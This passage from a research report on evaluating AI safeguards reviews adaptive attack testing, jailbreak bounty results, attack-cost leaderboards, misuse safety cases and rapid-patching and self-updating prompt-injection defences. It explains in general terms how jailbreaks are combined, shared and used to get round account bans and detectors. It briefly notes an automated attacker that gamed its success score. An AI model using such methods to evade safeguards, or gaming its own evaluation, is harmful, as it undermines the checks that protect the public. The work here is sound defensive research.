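One successful attack shows that a defence can fail, but a failed attack shows only that this attack did not work. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender must show that no attack within the threat model succeeds. A mathematical proof can sometimes show this, but testing cannot, because nobody can try every possible attack.

Running more trials of the same attack helps only a little. If an attack fails on 80 tasks out of 80, its true success rate on similar tasks is probably below about 4%, but that estimate doesn't apply to a different attack. Random testing is even weaker. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion trials, whereas an attacker can search for the fault directly.

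The field's history is a further reason for caution. The developers of the thirteen image defences had mostly attacked their own work and failed to break it, perhaps because they had the least reason to want it broken, even though they knew it best. Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen. They chose those defences because each illustrated a different idea, so the result is hard to dismiss even though the sample was not random.

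A tester can still learn something from a failed attack by checking that it could have succeeded. The simplest check is to run the attack against the same system without the defence. If it fails there too, as the attacks on the workspace tasks did, the defence has not been tested. Another check is to loosen the limits on the attacker. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker who can change an image without restriction should succeed every time, so a lower success rate means the attack is faulty. For Progent, running the new attack on the undefended agent would show how much the polite wording had weakened the attack.

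Failed attacks are stronger evidence that a defence works when the attackers are varied, skilled and motivated. An open contest with prizes is a better test than a few hours of attacks by the defence's own developers. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the attackers who took part and the time they had.

### What a convincing test reports

An evaluation report should begin with the threat model and the exact system tested. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends stating the defence's configuration, the model version, the number of queries allowed and what the attacker could observe. It classes any test of a fixed attack on a fixed defence as non-adaptive, whatever the defence's developers call it. If the developers change the defence after the test, they need to test it again with a new attack designed for the new version.

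Readers also need to know how the testers adapted the attack, which other attacks they tried, and whether outsiders could try to break the defence. Tramèr and colleagues blame some of the poor tests on papers that described only the final, successful attack, so others could not learn how its inventors had found it. If a defence can be released safely, publishing its code makes it much easier for outsiders to try to break it.

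The results should combine different attacks by counting a target as broken if any of them succeeds on it. If three attacks each succeed on a different 30% of targets, an attacker who can try all three will succeed on 90%. The report should also state the number of trials and give success rates both per attempt and per target. If a model judges whether attacks succeeded, a person should check a sample of its judgements. Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker sometimes learned to raise its score without achieving anything, for instance by getting a model to repeat a string of characters.

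Finally, the report should include how much the defence interferes with legitimate use. Attacks on PIGuard had a lower success rate, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its AgentDojo tasks with PIGuard, down from 74% without a defence.

A complete claim can still be short. One for an email agent might read: "Attackers knew the filter's design and parameters and saw its score after each attempt, with up to 800 attempts per task. They succeeded in 12 of 80 tasks with the filter and 60 of 80 without it. The agent completed 70% of ordinary tasks with the filter and 74% without it."

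## Measuring the cost of an attack and estimating misuse from it

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks for every AI system whose safeguards they tested. Because attackers can nearly always break a safeguard, testing only whether they can tells a developer little. However, some systems took minutes to break and others took many hours, a difference that matters to someone deciding whether to attempt an attack. Evaluators have therefore begun to measure attacks in hours, dollars and computation.

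Other branches of computer security have long measured the effort needed to break a system, which they call its "work factor". Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, imagine asking two models to write a defamatory article. One complies immediately and the other on the tenth attempt, but a test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100%.

One proposed way to measure the cost of an attack is to count the arithmetic operations it uses, including those of any model that writes the prompts or judges the answers. In tests on three sizes of one open-weight model, a simple attack built from stock templates succeeded within ten attempts 99%, 98% and 94% of the time. Although these rates are similar, reaching 50% success took 8 trillion operations on the smallest model and 23 trillion on the largest. A more elaborate attack on the largest model took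 400 trillion and had a lower final success rate, 73%. An attacker would choose the templates, so the relevant figure is the number of operations used by the least demanding attack that works.

Computation is a reasonable measure for fully automated attacks, but it leaves out human effort and work that someone else has already done. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a list would count as zero operations.

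### Hours of human effort

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on the human effort that goes into attacks, from tests of its "constitutional classifiers". These are filters trained on examples that a model generates from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month bounty programme in which 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

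In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, and then four participants got through all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal and another to be borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000. The 339 people who had answered at least one question spent a total of about 3,700 hours on the challenge.

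The participants collectively spent roughly 3,700 hours to find the flaw, and most of those hours went to people who never found it. The winning entry came from a team of two who had at most a week, so a universal jailbreak does not necessarily take 3,700 hours. How long a lone attacker would need depends on whether he resembles the winners or the other participants.

Anthropic names two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them.

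*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further bounty tests of the older design and three successors. One successor, the exchange classifier, reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The two-stage version first runs a filter that needs little compute, which selects the conversations that a better filter then examines. In the final version, the first filter reads the model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues call a flaw "high-risk" if it yields sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and universal if it works on all eight.

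| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Of which universal | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for the universal ones |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal one |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours |

The averages include only people who succeeded, so they understate how long a typical participant would need.

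The final version had the lowest rate of high-risk flaws, but that rate is based on only one flaw, found in about 1,700 hours of attacks. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 high-risk flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would reveal one or none nearly half the time. This is some evidence that the final version is more robust than the older design, but almost none that it is more robust than the exchange classifier. Even this calculation assumes that every attempt is independent, when one person may make thousands of similar ones.

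Whether a universal jailbreak is found also depends on who searches for it. Bounty participants found none for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The hours it takes to find a jailbreak can only be compared if testers agree on what counts as one, and people can disagree about this too. HEAL Security reports that Anthropic announced over 1,000 hours of bounty testing on its Claude Fable 5 model without a universal jailbreak, and that a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards within days of release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that the claimed bypass was not a real jailbreak.

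A jailbreak may also make the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of the attacks that had worked against the older design to a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker whose jailbreak succeeds may therefore still have to spend time finding and correcting mistakes, though how much depends on the jailbreak.

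### A forty-fold difference between two models

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. For each, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to requests about biological misuse. The search took 10 minutes on the earlier system, because a publicly known weakness still worked. On the later one it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak.

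Both jailbreaks worked about equally well once found, so comparing success rates would have shown almost no difference between the systems. The institute expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours. It also warns that its compliance measure does not show whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

The forty-fold figure compares two systems on one subject, and the UK AI Security Institute found very uneven progress elsewhere. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. The same model was often much easier to break on subjects other than biological misuse. Open-weight models were particularly hard to defend because users can disable the added filters. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness.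 The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into their safeguards.

### A price in dollars

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, published a leaderboard that measures the cost of an attack in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

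They tested the combinations in three rounds to save money. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Those that passed then had to work on half of 24 new requests. The remaining combinations were tested on the full set of 72 requests, and any that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks for that domain.

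| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have to try more than 300 combinations on average, at an estimated cost of $14,000. If working combinations are rarer, the cost is higher, and if none exist, random search cannot succeed.

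The floor applies only to an attacker who searches this way. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies because running them at this scale would have cost too much, but they acknowledge that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) supports this. Fixed disguises almost never worked on those two models, and most successful attacks were adaptive. The leaderboard is therefore good for identifying weak safeguards but much less informative about how strong the best ones are.

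Expertise also reduces the effort an attack takes. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. An attacker with that expert's knowledge would probably succeed within the first few tries.

The dollar amounts depend heavily on how costs are counted. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain at $24. An appendix to the technical report puts it at $206, using a method that discounts near-duplicates and includes the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable. The four models rank the same either way. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain tested, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

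These figures cover only what the attacker would pay to use the model, assuming he already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out his time and any accounts he loses. However, the automatic judges missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so more combinations may work than the table shows. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

### Success over repeated attempts

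The success rate for a single attempt is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes if attackers can easily try many times. Prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The rate rose more slowly than it would have if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

The success rate would rise this slowly if each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. The expected rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as observed. If this is right, an attacker who has failed a hundred times should move to another target, because the current one is almost certainly among the 37%.

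But the same figures are equally consistent with the assumption that each attempt on the remaining 37% has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The success rate after a hundred attempts would still be about 63%, but after 10,000 it would reach 86%. A test that stops at a hundred attempts cannot distinguish between the two assumptions, and an automated attacker may well be able to make 10,000.

It is not entirely clear what the Opus 4.5 figures measure. Narisetty and colleagues say they come from coding tasks, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* says they come from a benchmark of "very strong" attacks by the security firm Gray Swan. Attack success depends heavily on the setting, as the results for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, show. Citing that model's system card (the developer's published test results), VentureBeat reports that attacks in a restricted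 coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. Extra safeguards lowered the last figure to 57.1%.

Later models did much better on a newer benchmark. TechFeed reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time with one attempt and 5.5% with fifteen, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. If the attempts were independent, the fifteen-attempt rates would be about 7.2% and 3.0%, so here too some targets seem to be harder than others. The newer benchmark replaced one on which Anthropic's models had scored nearly perfectly, and it uses different attacks, so the 2.0% is not comparable with the 33.6% or 63.0% for Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Opus 5 as a browser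 agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but the true attack success rate on similar scenarios could still be about 2%.

A success rate can also be low because it is counted per attempt. In one of its own browser tests, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported that 1.4% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Readers cannot tell from this figure how many environments had at least one successful attack.

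### From hours to a safety case

An attack that takes seven hours or $14,000 may deter some people but not others, so to estimate how much misuse a safeguard prevents, a developer also has to know how much effort potential misusers are willing to make. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine this information with measurements of the time or money an attack takes. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated limit.

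The example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the person spends more than two weeks on it.

The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that represents what a misuser would need to know. Red teamers then try to get answers to these requests from the protected assistant. A grader compares each answer with what the assistant would say without safeguards and scores it from 0 (no help) to 1 (equally helpful). Each red teamer's results form an evasion-cost curve, which shows the number of requests fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

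Clymer and colleagues recommend testing account bans separately. Repeated bans would leave the red teamers less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a penalty to their time. A separate red team determines the size of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. Experts then adjust it for illegal methods the red team cannot use.

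Suppose a red teamer needs 25 hours to find a jailbreak and would have lost three accounts in the process. If replacing an account takes 15 hours, the safeguards add 25 + 45 = 70 hours to the attack. If criminals can buy verified accounts and replace one in two hours, the safeguards add only 31 hours. More than half of the first estimate depends on the ban test, which doesn't measure how well the model refuses.

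### Who would still go ahead?

The next step is to compare the effort an attack requires with the effort people are willing to make, which Clymer and colleagues measure as the time a misuser would spend on an attempt. Suppose there are 100 would-be misusers, of whom 60 would spend 20 hours, 30 would spend 100 and 10 would spend 500. Most of these people would spend much less than the two-week minimum, but small numbers keep the arithmetic simple. With an unprotected assistant, the task takes 15 hours, so all 100 could complete it. Safeguards that add 70 hours raise the total to 85, so only 40 people could still complete it.

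| Hours added by safeguards | Total hours | People still willing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 7 | 22 | 40 |
| 70 | 85 | 40 |
| 85 | 100 | 40 |
| 90 | 105 | 10 |

Most of the benefit comes at two points. Going from 5 to 7 added hours deters 60 people, but going from 7 to 85 deters nobody else. The forty-fold improvement that the UK AI Security Institute measured, from 10 minutes to seven hours, would have deterred those 60 people. If they had been willing to spend 25 hours instead of 20, the same improvement would have deterred no one. In reality, the time people are willing to spend presumably varies more smoothly, but the number an extra hour deters still depends on how many are close to giving up.

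### The uplift model

This example assumes that everyone who puts in enough hours succeeds. Clymer and colleagues instead use a probability of success, p(t), that rises with the time t a person invests. The expected harm in a year is

risk = a × D × average of p(t) over the time misusers would invest

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a success. The developer calculates this risk with and without the assistant. The difference is the assistant's "uplift", meaning the harm it adds.

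Safeguards enter the model as a delay. Let Q be the number of harmful requests that a novice would make per hour with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) the hours needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

p with safeguards, after r/Q + E(r) hours = p without safeguards, after r/Q hours

In words, a person who has obtained the same answers has the same chance of success, but has spent E(r) more hours getting there.

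Suppose the 70 hours all come at the beginning, as they would if a person first had to find a universal jailbreak. Someone with 100 hours then has 30 left, and is as likely to succeed as someone who spends 30 hours with an unprotected assistant. The table gives invented chances of success for the three groups.

| Time available | People | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
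|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 hours | 30 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 500 hours | 10 | 5% | 11% | 10% |
| Expected successes | | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

The unprotected assistant adds 2.4 expected successes and the protected one adds 0.8, so the safeguards remove two thirds of the uplift. They hardly affect the ten most determined people, who account for 1.0 of the 1.6 successes that remain. A longer delay would have little effect on these people unless it took up a large part of their 500 hours.

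The developer multiplies the uplift by the damage per success and compares the result with the limit it has set. Under the safety case, it keeps testing after release and promises that if the estimated risk is heading above the limit, it will correct the problem within a month, restricting access if necessary.

### When a rival is easier to break

Now suppose a rival service offers an equally capable assistant whose safeguards add only 5 hours to the task. The task takes 20 hours with that assistant, and all 100 people are willing to spend that long. The first developer's safeguards still work as well as they did in the test, but they no longer reduce the number of people who can complete the task.

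FAR.AI's results suggest that such gaps exist, since a universal jailbreak for one leading model cost $58 and the search found none for two others. The announcement argues that overall security depends greatly on the weakest models within reach. A weakly protected model matters less, however, if it is also less capable or if misusers do not know that it is weakly protected. A later section covers how often people who meet a refusal move to another model.

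Uplift is the difference between the risk with the assistant and the risk without it. This measure can give an awkward answer when the rival is already available. All 100 people can then complete the task whether or not the first developer releases anything, so the first assistant's uplift is zero even if it has no safeguards. If two developers both release weakly safeguarded assistants, each can truthfully say that its assistant adds nothing to the risk from the other's.

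Clymer and colleagues define the baseline as a world in which no AI assistant is deployed. This avoids the problem but attributes to one developer harm that might have happened anyway. A regulator interested in total misuse would have to model all the available services together, and would find that improving the strong safeguards achieves nothing until someone improves the weak ones. Raising the rival's delay from 5 hours to 7 would deter 60 people.

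### Are the red teamers like real misusers?

The safety case requires red teamers who are at least as capable as the misusers they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring people with a record of evading safeguards and giving them every resource a novice could get, including other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks sold on black markets. The time an expert takes should then be a cautious estimate of the time a novice would need, because a novice would usually take longer.

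Skilled people still have to try hard. An employee with shares in the company may not want to delay a release, and a contractor on a flat wage may get bored. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose paying bonuses to contractors and bounties to outsiders, and ensuring that neither group has a financial stake in the developer.

The size of the reward matters too. If one participant in Anthropic's first bounty had won the full $15,000, that would have been $5 for each hour that all participants together spent. The prizes in the public challenge came to about $15 an hour. Some people attack AI models for fun or reputation, so low pay does not make these results worthless. But experts who could earn more elsewhere may have stayed away, and a misuser who badly wants the information may be more persistent than someone hoping for a prize.

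### One person's search can serve everyone

Evasion-cost curves describe how long each person takes, but a universal jailbreak needs to be found only once. In the example, one of the ten most determined people could spend 70 hours finding it and then post it online. If the others need an hour to find and use the post, the task takes them 16 hours in total, and all 100 people can complete it. The average time spent on evasion falls from 70 hours to less than 2, even though the safeguards are as hard to break as before.

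To allow for this, Clymer and colleagues have their red team keep looking for published jailbreaks after release, and have the developer offer bounties and buy jailbreaks on the black market when the price falls to what a novice might pay. They also simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes all the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because people need time to complete an attempt after the jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within a month would be in time.

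The three months follow from the simulation's inputs, including the assumed length of an attempt. The paper concedes that the argument is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests or happen within days. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the number of attempts, but a widely publicised one might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The developer can also learn about the jailbreak from the publicity, and the outcome then depends on how quickly the developer can fix it.

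### Guessing how much effort people would make

Red teamers can roughly measure the hours needed to evade a safeguard, but no comparable test exists for how much effort attackers would be willing to put in. Clymer and colleagues rely on expert surveys for that. People planning mass harm are rare and secretive, so the experts have few cases to learn from, and those they know about may not be typical.

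In the earlier example, where safeguards add seven hours, changing one group's limit from 20 hours to 25 raises the number of people still willing from 40 to 100. An expert is unlikely to know that limit to within five hours. Developers should therefore report results for several plausible distributions and check whether the conclusion holds for all of them.

Time is also an incomplete measure of what deters people. The safeguards in the example include reporting the worst cases to the police, but the ban test measures a lost account only in extra hours. A person willing to spend another 15 hours may stop at once if he expects the police to contact him, so the model probably underestimates this effect of safeguards. It may overestimate their effect in other ways, because a misuser can change his plan to need fewer answers from the assistant, while the model assumes that he makes the same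 requests in the same order as he would without safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and call the model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". To compensate, they choose cautious values, so that the estimated risk is more likely to be too high than too low. But the effects of these choices multiply. If a developer doubles the estimated number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per success, the estimated risk becomes eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations this cautious would raise false alarms and burden developers unnecessarily.

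## Updating a defence as attacks change

The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues depends on the developer correcting a failing safeguard within a month. For routine updates, the developer adds each jailbreak it finds to the training data for its model and filters, and releases new versions every 24 hours. How well these updates work depends on how quickly attacks spread and whether an update stops attacks other than the one that prompted it.

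### From a new attack to a patch

The defender first has to notice the attack, which is hard because the existing filter missed it. Defenders find such attacks by reviewing the model's answers afterwards, following online forums and paying bounties. Next, a person or a program labels the suspicious messages as attacks or harmless. The defender then changes the defence, often by adding a rule or retraining a filter, since retraining a large model takes much longer. Before releasing the new version, the defender runs it on ordinary messages to count how many it wrongly blocks, and on old attacks to check that it still stops them.

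Suppose that successful attacks begin at a rate of n a day and double every h days, until a patch stops them after T days. The total number of successful attacks is then about

1.44 × n × h × (2^(T/h) − 1)

The table gives the totals for an attack that starts at 10 successes a day.

| Days until the patch | Attacks double every 2 days | Attacks double every 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 |
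| 5 | 134 | 57 |
| 7 | 298 | 84 |
| 14 | 3,664 | 202 |

Patching after five days instead of seven prevents more than half the damage from the fast-spreading attack, but only a third of the damage from the slow one. Releasing the patch without checking it on ordinary messages might save one of the seven days, which would prevent 96 successes for the fast-spreading attack. But if the service handles a million ordinary messages a day and the unchecked patch wrongly blocks an extra 0.1% of them, it blocks 1,000 more every day until someone notices.

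The formula assumes that the patch stops every attack. If it stops only 90% of them and the rest keep doubling every two days, attacks return to their pre-patch rate in less than a week.

Like the safety case, fast patching works better against harms that take weeks of access than against those that need only a few answers. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) adds that the developer gains time if people usually try a new jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, before using it for anything dangerous.

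### Ten months of jailbreaks

To find out how quickly a jailbreak detector goes out of date, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled *JailbreaksOverTime*, a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The harmless requests came from real users of a public chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers simulated the other 3,000 using archived copies of a website where people voted for jailbreaks that worked. They drew ten a day from 76 jailbreaks on the site and attached a different harmful request to each. About half the draws favoured the jailbreaks with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users.

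The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Its confidence fell slowly, so most of its labels remained correct for a long time. The researchers therefore tried updating it without paying people to label more messages. Each week, they used the current detector to label the new messages, then retrained it as if all its labels were correct.

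At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the self-labelling detector missed 0.3%. Retraining on true labels did no better. Self-labelling worked less well when the first detector had only a week of labelled data. The next table shows the share of jailbreaks caught in that case, at a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

| Retraining | With its own labels | With true labels |
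|---|---|---|
| Every week | 97.3% | 99.8% |
| Every month | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Every two months | 95.5% | 99.6% |
| Never | 95.5% | 95.5% |

Self-labelling was no better than leaving the detector unchanged when the detector started out weak and was updated infrequently. To save money on training data, the researchers also tried retraining the better-prepared detector each week on only the half of the messages it classified with the least confidence. It then caught slightly fewer jailbreaks than the unchanged one.

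The study's main limitation is that it assumes attackers neither know about the detector nor try to get around it. Jailbreaks changed partly because AI companies kept training their models to resist the old ones, but nobody in the data was reacting to this detector. The 3,000 simulated jailbreaks also reuse the same 76 texts, which probably makes the drift look slower than it would be among attackers who write their own. The study therefore shows that self-labelling can keep up with jailbreaks as they change over time, which is much easier than keeping up with attackers who are trying to evade the detector.

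Self-labelling also fails on attacks that are very different from those the detector already recognises. If the detector recognises 90% of a new kind of attack, its labels are mostly right and retraining can teach it to catch the rest. If it recognises only 10%, the other 90% enter the training data marked as harmless, and the next version may learn to let them all through.

### Recognising an attack by its effect

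Piet and colleagues built a second monitor for new attacks. It tests what a message does and ignores how it is worded. The monitor starts when the protected model gives a harmful answer. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request it carries. The monitor then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends them to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

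Piet and colleagues tried both detectors on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were not in the dataset. Among prompts that had produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% of one kind and 79% of the other, while the self-labelling detector caught 10% and 14%. On the main dataset, the monitor was the less accurate of the two detectors, catching 95.9% of effective jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 1%. It also misses jailbreaks written for one specific request, because they stop working when the monitor substitutes another.

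The monitor cannot prevent the harmful answer that sets it off, so it is more useful for finding new attacks than for blocking them. Piet and colleagues suggest that analysts could check what it flags and add the confirmed attacks to the first detector's training data. The monitor's false-positive rate makes fully automatic retraining risky.

### Learning from one example

Once a defender has an example of a new attack, they also need to block similar attacks. Peng and colleagues used a language model to imitate such an example with many different harmful requests, making up to 1,000 attempts for each type of jailbreak, and trained a filter on the results. They tested this on six known types of jailbreak and three language models.

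After the filter had learned from one example of each type, the success rate of further attacks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants that the researchers had held back, such as a request in a different code, it fell by a factor of more than 15. Much of this improvement came from the imitations. Across both tests, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the filter trained only on the original examples, and 1.3% of the time with the full set of imitations. Another defence, which used text patterns written by a language model, did well against the original types but lost much more of its effectiveness on the variants than the filter did.

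The number of harmless requests that the filter refused barely increased. This result makes the filter look slightly better than it is, because the researchers took the harmless training examples and the harmless test requests from the same collection.

Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so no attacker in the experiment could study the updated filter to find a way past it. They warn that people who know the method may be able to design attacks that exploit it. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since adopted rapid response in its "ASL-3" safeguards, a stricter set of protections for its more capable models.

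### Testing daily patches fairly

An ordinary red-team test can make daily patching look useless. If the test contains 60 harmful requests, a red teamer who finds a universal jailbreak in the morning can get all 60 answers before the patch arrives that night. Clymer and colleagues argue that a real misuser could use only a few answers a day, because most of the work happens away from the model, so the patch would block the jailbreak after far fewer answers.

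They propose that during the test, the developer should patch every 24 hours or as soon as a red teamer has obtained a day's worth of useful answers (three in their example), whichever comes first. The developer must not train on the red team's attempts in any other way, because that would make the safeguards unusually good against those particular people.

Strong safeguards also make patching harder to evaluate, because red teamers rarely find a jailbreak to patch and the result depends on a few lucky finds. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different red teamers, who continue the test from there. Averaging over these runs gives a steadier estimate of how much the patches help.

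The three-answer limit may be too low, however. A misuser who expects a patch tonight has good reason to ask everything he can today and save the answers. He could easily get more than three useful answers this way, although he can't avoid the patch completely because he may not yet know what he will need to ask next month. A developer could repeat the test with limits of three, ten and thirty to see how much the conclusion depends on the limit.

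### Training against an automated attacker

Developers can patch a weakness only after someone has found it. To find weaknesses earlier, they can train an automated attacker against the defence and use its successful attacks to improve the defence. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes a system in which a language model starts with attack strategies from published research, tries them on the defending model and uses the failed attempts to devise new ones. The defending model then adapts to the attacks, and the cycle repeats.

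In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) studied a similar process in a simulated computer network. The attacker starts on one of 13 machines and tries to reach and disrupt a critical server. The defender can inspect machines, remove malicious software, set up decoys and restore machines to a safe state. The defender had learned to stop two scripted attackers completely.

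The researchers then let the attacker flood a machine with traffic, and break in with a 10% chance of detection instead of 95%. They trained an attacker to use these new abilities while the defender stayed fixed, then retrained the defender against it. The table shows the share of time steps in which the attacker disrupted the server.

| New abilities | Original defender | Retrained defender |
|---|---|---|
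| Flooding | 43% | 0% |
| Stealthy break-ins | 71% | 8% |
| Both | 63% | 0% |

The retrained defender still stopped the two scripted attackers, although doing so caused slightly more disruption. It had continued to train against them while learning to handle the new attacker.

These figures cover only one turn each. Potteiger and colleagues did not train another attacker against the retrained defender, so the zeros show only that it can beat an attacker that has stopped learning. Their results for a second defender are a reason for caution, because it had also stopped both scripted attackers, but a trained attacker with no new abilities disrupted the server 66% of the time.

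### Defences that write their own rules

Some systems from 2026 update themselves while in use. One of them, CAITLYN (Liang, Xu et al., 2026), protects AI agents from prompt injection with a library of detection rules and model-based checks. When an attack gets through, a language model writes a candidate rule. The system accepts the rule only if it catches every example of the attack it was written for and flags no more than one harmless sample from a small test set. A further filter removes rules that are too broad.

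Liang and colleagues tested this on 200 new attacks that hid false information, such as a wrong contact address, in otherwise normal files and web pages. Before the update, 77% to 80% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the agent. Four new rules cut this to about 39%, but the system had access to half of these attacks when it wrote the rules. A separate experiment tested detection only on attacks the system had not seen. In that experiment, four other rules raised the catch rate from 16% to 30%.

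The improvement was also uneven. Three of the nine families of attack fell to almost zero, four hardly changed, and two had never worked. In 59 of 77 runs, the attempt to write a rule produced nothing the system would accept.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that updates an agent's defences without retraining the model. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent did something harmful. If so, the system writes a short policy describing the warning signs and the right response. Before later tasks, it adds the most relevant policies to the agent's instructions. An attack therefore has to succeed once before the system can learn from it.

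The researchers tested the self-evolving defence against attackers that revised their prompts in response to the defended agent. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one such attacker succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 80% against the best fixed defence and 18% against the self-evolving one. A second attacker succeeded 50%, 35% and 8% of the time in the same three conditions. The advantage was smaller on models that were already harder to attack. On GLM-5.2, for example, the second attacker succeeded 10.1% of the time against the best fixed defence and 8.5% against the self-evolving one.

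Le and colleagues also tested whether continued learning helped. In one long series of attacks on GLM-5.2, 23.4% succeeded without a defence. The success rate fell to 13.4% when the system stopped learning after the first 100 harmful requests, and to 9.4% when it kept learning. Most of the reduction came from the early policies, but the later ones lowered the rate further.

### How updates go wrong

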